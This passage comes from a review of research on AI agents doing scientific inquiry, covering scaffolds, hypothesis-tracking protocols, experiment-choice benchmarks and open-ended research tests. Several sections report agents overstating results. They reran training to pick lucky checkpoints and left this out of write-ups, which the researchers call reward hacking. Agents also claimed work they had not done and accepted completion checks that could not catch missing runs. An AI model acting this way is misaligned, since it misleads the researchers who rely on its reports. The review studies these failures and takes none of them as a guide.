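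These shares depend on which models and scaffolds the researchers chose. GPT-4o, released in 2024, got 30% of the reasoning questions about ions right, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 70%. The two scaffolds differed mainly in how the model wrote down its actions. A study of three equally capable models in a wide range of scaffolds could produce the opposite result. The framework's website, LamaLab's *Corral*, lists scaffolds for planning and reflection that this study did not test. The researchers list as a limitation that the scores reflect what minimal scaffolds can achieve. The abstract's statement that "scaffold engineering alone cannot repair" the failures is therefore too strong.

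The 1.5% figure understates how much even the two simple scaffolds mattered. GPT-OSS-120B never built a catalyst surface with ReAct but always did with tool calling, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified more molecules with ReAct. The statistical model assumes that a scaffold has the same effect on every underlying model, so opposite effects partly cancel out.

Many of GPT-OSS-120B's problems were with formatting. It produced malformed responses in 41% of its traces, often by omitting a closing tag that ReAct required, and the scaffold did not repair them. The model did well in the word games described earlier, so its low scores here do not show that it is incapable of inquiry.

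A scaffold can also affect whether a model still has the evidence it gathered earlier. When the conversation became too long, the software shortened earlier tool results to 100 characters. This resembles the ARC-AGI-3 scaffold that deleted old moves. The paper does not report how often the shortening happened.

Claude labeled only ReAct traces, which contain explicit reasoning, so the labels cannot show that the reasoning patterns were the same in both scaffolds. Experts separately read 773 traces of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o from both scaffolds. They marked 240 places where Claude stated a plan in the ReAct traces, but only 34 in the tool-calling traces. The recorded behavior clearly changed, but ReAct may have improved Claude's planning or only made its plans visible.

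Even if the underlying model caused most of the failures, next-token prediction might not be responsible. All three models had also been post-trained, and any stage of training could have contributed. Ríos-García and colleagues use "base model" for everything inside the scaffold, although the term often means a model with no post-training. Science News reports that agents built on reasoning models had yet to be tested, but GPT-OSS-120B does reason before answering.

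One model solved 73% of the circuit attempts and another solved none. As in the medical tests, such large differences between models are evidence against blaming next-token prediction alone. The study doesn't include a pretrained model without post-training, which would be needed to measure how much post-training helped or harmed.

Tests of newer models better support the view that the underlying model matters. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, tested models from two companies in the same scaffold, called Albert, at the UK research agency ARIA. The models ran experiments in five invented worlds, each with about five scientific laws unlike those on Earth. Scores rose sharply over about six months of model releases. GPT-5.5 found all five laws in the chemistry world, but no more than three in ecology, physics or genetics. These scores are the best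 of three runs and include no penalty for false laws, so they show what the models could discover but not how reliably. In a separate test of designing alloys, adding code or long-term memory to Albert brought surprisingly little automatic benefit.

### Making agents record their beliefs

A scaffold can require an agent to do what the labeled agents often failed to do. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, introduced the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol in July 2026. It keeps a permanent record of each hypothesis and works as follows:

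1. The agent proposes a hypothesis and an observation that would test it. It also gives a starting probability, with a reason.
2. It runs a test and records whether the result supports the hypothesis, counts against it or is inconclusive.
3. It states a new probability and explains the change. For calculations and analyses, the software accepts the change only if the agent certifies that the result is trustworthy.
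4. It can declare a hypothesis supported only at a probability of at least 0.8, and refuted only at 0.2 or below. It can shelve a hypothesis it can't test further if it gives a reason.
5. It can refine a hypothesis or merge several into one, but only if they have evidence attached or have already received a verdict.

The protocol was tested on questions about crystals. The agent had to find which structure a particular machine-learned model of atomic forces favors for each compound in a family, and explain the pattern. In one run, an explanation based on the arrangement of electrons began at 0.50 and fell to 0.14 after testing. The agent replaced it with a refined version that began at 0.58 and fell to 0.18, then turned to other explanations.

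For comparison, Takahara and Mizoguchi also tested an agent that made and revised plans but did not use the protocol. It had the same underlying model, GPT-5.5, and the same computing tools. They ran each agent three times. Tests made up 83% of the planning agent's steps, and belief updates made up none. With the protocol, the agent followed evidence with a belief update 78% of the time. A scaffold can therefore greatly change how often an agent records the effect of evidence on its hypotheses, even if the underlying model stays the same.

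Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers counted belief updates. The protocol provides a tool for updating beliefs, and each accepted use counts as an update, whereas the planning agent could change its mind without stating a new belief. The researchers acknowledge that a prompt asking for beliefs might also have worked, but they did not test one. They compared the agents' steps, not the accuracy of their final explanations, so it is unclear whether the protocol leads to better science.

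The protocol doesn't guarantee severe tests either. Every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended up supported. The agent may have been right to trust these ideas, or it may not have tried hard enough to disprove them. Merged hypotheses started at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold for support, and so needed little further evidence.

The underlying model still made a large difference. GPT-5.5 proposed an average of 14.7 hypotheses per run and either reached a verdict on each one or shelved it. GPT-5.4-mini proposed an average of 6.7 and left 36% unresolved. In one run, the older GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations, but never linked the results to any of the hypotheses.

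All the probabilities are the agent's own judgments. One hypothesis fell from 0.35 to 0.16 after a single result. By Bayes' rule, the result was therefore about 2.8 times as likely if the hypothesis was false as if it was true. The agent has to explain the change in words but does not have to give or defend that ratio. Filbry and colleagues found that reasoning models with code could calculate such updates accurately. They recommend letting the model do so while the scaffold keeps an explicit record of its beliefs. The protocol already provides the record and could add an independent check of the evidence and the arithmetic.

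## Choosing experiments in AI research

The laboratory agents had to carry out their experiments as well as choose them, so a badly formatted command could be mistaken for poor scientific judgment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) splits these jobs between two models. The model under test, called the Researcher, decides what to try and interprets the results. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code and reports back. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than human experts as the Researcher, but agents failed badly in three other research tests published between July and October 2026.

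### Measuring efficiency

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight tasks in AI research and keep them secret so that no model can train on them. They published one similar task that they did not use. In it, the Researcher selects 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. A small model trains on the selection, and the score is its next-token loss, averaged over the languages. The pool has only 12 million tokens of Zulu, so giving each language an equal share means repeating the Zulu text more than four times. One experiment could test whether that repetition helps.

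Each attempt may use up to 40 hours of computing on one chip, within 120 hours overall. The Researcher sees how each submission scores on one set of data, but a second, hidden set decides the result. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same Coder and the same limits. The experts could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best expert attempt on each task became the standard for this measure:

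compute multiplier = expert's computing time to reach a score / model's computing time to reach it

The multiplier is the time the expert took to reach the lower of the two final scores, divided by the time the model took to reach it. If the expert used all 40 hours and the model passed the expert's final score after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model finished its 40 hours at a lower score, which the expert passed after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

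Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, compared with 0.03 for GPT-4. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied greatly between tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the newest models with the experts only indirectly, by measuring them against the slightly older Opus 5.0 and converting the result using Opus 5.0's ratio to the experts. They are more confident in the trend, in which the best models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since.

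The multiplier includes the computing time that experiments use but not the model's thinking. Even so, an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an attempt by an expert cost $9,123, including salary.

### Good experiments or knowledge of the field

A model can get a high multiplier either by learning a lot from each experiment and choosing the next one accordingly, or by starting with such a good recipe that it needs few experiments. *TasteVal* doesn't separate the two, so it is unknown what share of the 2.3 multiplier comes from choosing experiments well. Several of its results suggest that knowledge of the field matters a great deal.

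Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model sort 540 submissions by originality. "Tuned" submissions adjust the settings of an existing recipe, "composed" ones combine published methods, "modified" ones change at least one of those methods, and "invented" ones contain something new. None of the 540 was "invented", nor were any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. Most submissions from runs with a multiplier above 0.5 were "composed", as were 72% of the experts' submissions. Finding a good combination of published methods depends heavily on knowing what has been published, and the experts had only 4 to 16 paid hours to read up on their subject.

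The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from chance. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Its estimated multiplier was still about 1.7, although the margin of error includes 1. If a model interprets results less carefully than the experts and still matches them, its strength probably lies in the ideas it starts with.

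The newer models learned during a run. Fable 5.1 improved its chosen submission after the first 30 hours in 43% of runs, compared with 21% for GPT-5. The much older o1 often just adjusted the settings of its first working solution.

The researchers also asked models to predict an experiment's score from its description and the run's earlier results. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error that random variation allows. An experiment with a predictable result has little expected information gain, so a model that predicts well can skip it. Predicting scores again requires both knowledge of the field and learning from the run.

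Researchers could separate them by making a model commit to all its experiments before seeing any results. If its multiplier hardly fell, the model had mostly relied on what it already knew.

### A method the models had not seen

The research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a post-training method better than a strong existing one, and gave each model 3,000 hours of computing (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method developed by people in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

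By a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training, and with equal training time it achieved 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also overstated their results by rerunning almost identical training and benefiting from the lucky runs. If a change has no effect on the average score, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will still be about 1.5 points above average. The models' reasoning shows that they recognized this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted its own reruns. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

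Newer models released while Epoch AI was finishing the study had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, which was the right hypothesis, but abandoned it after several negative experiments. Neither model fully solved the task, so a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle.

The 15% is a harsh measure because SDPO is a published success, and many human research projects don't produce one. *TasteVal* gave its experts the same task and limits as the models, but Epoch AI had no researchers attempt its task under the models' conditions. Epoch AI's test therefore shows that the models missed a discovery people had made, but not how they compare with a typical researcher on the same budget.

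### Two unpublished questions

In both of these tests, the agent had a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without one. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use and separate funds for computing. One question was how to describe and control the personas of language models. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it learned from. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

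The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem, including rented machines that kept crashing. But the authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents then abandoned the most ambitious ones after small tests on invented or hand-picked data. Bayes' rule shows why that is a mistake. Suppose an idea has a probability of 0.5 of being right. A small experiment would detect the effect 30% of the time if it is real, and would wrongly report one 5% of the time if it is not. A negative result lowers the probability only slightly:

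p(real | negative) = 0.7 × 0.5 / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.42

If the experiment were large enough to detect a real effect 90% of the time, a negative result would lower the probability that the effect exists to about 0.10. The agents treated negative results from less sensitive experiments as if they were equally strong evidence. The agent working on tables gave up six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no detector of the intended kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this "a huge leap".

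The agents committed to their approaches too early, though they had plenty of time and money left. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. A reviewing agent rejected every draft, for many of the reasons the human authors later gave, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again.

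Two papers are a small sample, and reviewers who know that an AI wrote a paper on their own question may judge it harshly. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report having no answer, which may have pushed them toward negative results. A software fault made the agents restart with only a short summary of their work, 14 times in one run and five in the other. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold and saw most of the same failures, so the first scaffold was probably not the main cause. Unlike the first agents, which underspent, Sol used most of its budget trying out hypotheses and had little left to properly test the one it chose.

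### Questions from the national laboratories

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of the same kind. Ten scientists proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers, which covered subjects such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials. All but one of the papers had an author from a US national laboratory. The scientists set out in advance what a successful follow-up must achieve.

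Nine agents attempted every problem. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, the proposed direction, and the conditions for success, and had to submit a new paper with code and logs. There was no time limit. GPT-6 Astra graded the papers on integrity (for example, whether the reported numbers matched the logs), completeness, and whether they met the scientist's conditions.

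None of the 135 papers met all three criteria, and 114 failed on integrity. In 68 papers, the agent claimed to have done work it had not done. The table shows four of the agents. The scientific and completeness criteria share a column because the same checklist covers both.

| Agent | Integrity criteria met | Scientific and completeness criteria met | Papers that passed on integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
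| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 84% | 11 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 80% | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 75% | 6 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 71% | 0 of 15 |

The zero partly reflects strict grading. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a paper passes each stage only if it meets every criterion counted there, so an agent can meet most of the criteria and still fail, as with the differential diagnoses. When Lee, Kim and colleagues required only 90% of the criteria for scientific success, GPT-6 Astra passed that stage with four of 15 papers.

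Many failures had little to do with choosing experiments. In 128 papers, required files or records, such as a dated plan written before the evaluation, were inadequate, while 83 papers missed the scientific targets. Nobody had pursued these directions before, so some targets may be unreachable. GPT-6 Astra also graded its own papers, which may have helped it rank first.

The records of the agents' work give better evidence about inquiry. The researchers read 64 of them and found that the agent had accepted inadequate checks of its own work in 58. In 34, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but carried on without fixing it. Fable 5 planned to test four families of formulas at two sizes, but its program scheduled them at only one. It built its completion check from the same schedule, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete and could not detect the missing runs.

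### Expecting no effect

A good inquirer also considers the null hypothesis, that an expected effect does not exist. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models propose hypotheses for puzzles taken from preprints (papers posted before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They invited the preprints' authors to rate the proposals, and 6,749 took part. Every model proposed null hypotheses far less often than people did.

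Models without reasoning tended to propose similar hypotheses, while the reasoning models' proposals were as diverse as the human authors'. So a lack of ideas does not fully explain the shortage of null hypotheses.

Kirgis and colleagues' agents began with positive claims and were quick to report that nothing worked when their experiments failed, so their behavior doesn't contradict the previous point. An agent that had taken the null hypothesis seriously from the start would have had a reason to design an experiment large enough to test it.

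A predictor trained on published papers might propose few null hypotheses because journals tend to favor positive results. This explanation would fit the argument from the data, but Bao and colleagues did not test what caused the difference.

### Scores, limits and familiar methods

*TasteVal* offers the most direct evidence on how much a visible score helps. In four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score, the scoring method and the scoring data from the models. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, these drops could be due to chance. The experts had worked with the score, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with experts who lacked it.

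Without a score, a researcher has to decide what counts as progress. Opus 5.0 and Opus 4.5 both built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data chosen to match its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on a held-out part of its training data, and the results often predicted the real score poorly. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had reviews to guide them, but a verdict that is always "reject" doesn't show which revision helped.

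Models are also weaker than people at judging research plans that have no automatic score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts and 50% for guessing.

But a score is not enough, since Epoch AI's agents had one and still failed. *TasteVal* differs in that its tasks limit what the Researcher can change, and a good combination of known methods is enough to match the experts. Prime Intellect, an AI company, saw the same pattern when models competed on a scored task without internet access. The models differed widely in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results, but none found a fundamentally new method. The results of *TasteVal* and Epoch AI are compatible because a model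 can search known methods more efficiently than an expert and still miss a new one.

Limiting the set of hypotheses helps only if the set includes the correct one. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a physics test in which an agent has a simulator and four experiments to measure how a material conducts heat. The simulator sometimes leaves out part of the real physics, much as a list of eight suspects is incomplete if a ninth person stole the painting. When the simulator was incomplete, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. The strongest recent models can therefore sometimes notice that their set of hypotheses is too small.

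Familiarity with a method helped GPT-6 Astra in Epoch AI's test. But Fable 5.1 abandoned SDPO despite being familiar with it, so a model that knows a good hypothesis still needs to test it properly.

These comparisons don't establish that next-token prediction caused the failures. Every leading model in *TasteVal* was first pretrained to predict the next token, and the best multiplier still rose about 85-fold in three years. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers could explain why models do best when they have a score, but none of these studies varied the training. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents stop early because they learned from human text how much work a person can do in a day, although an agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.
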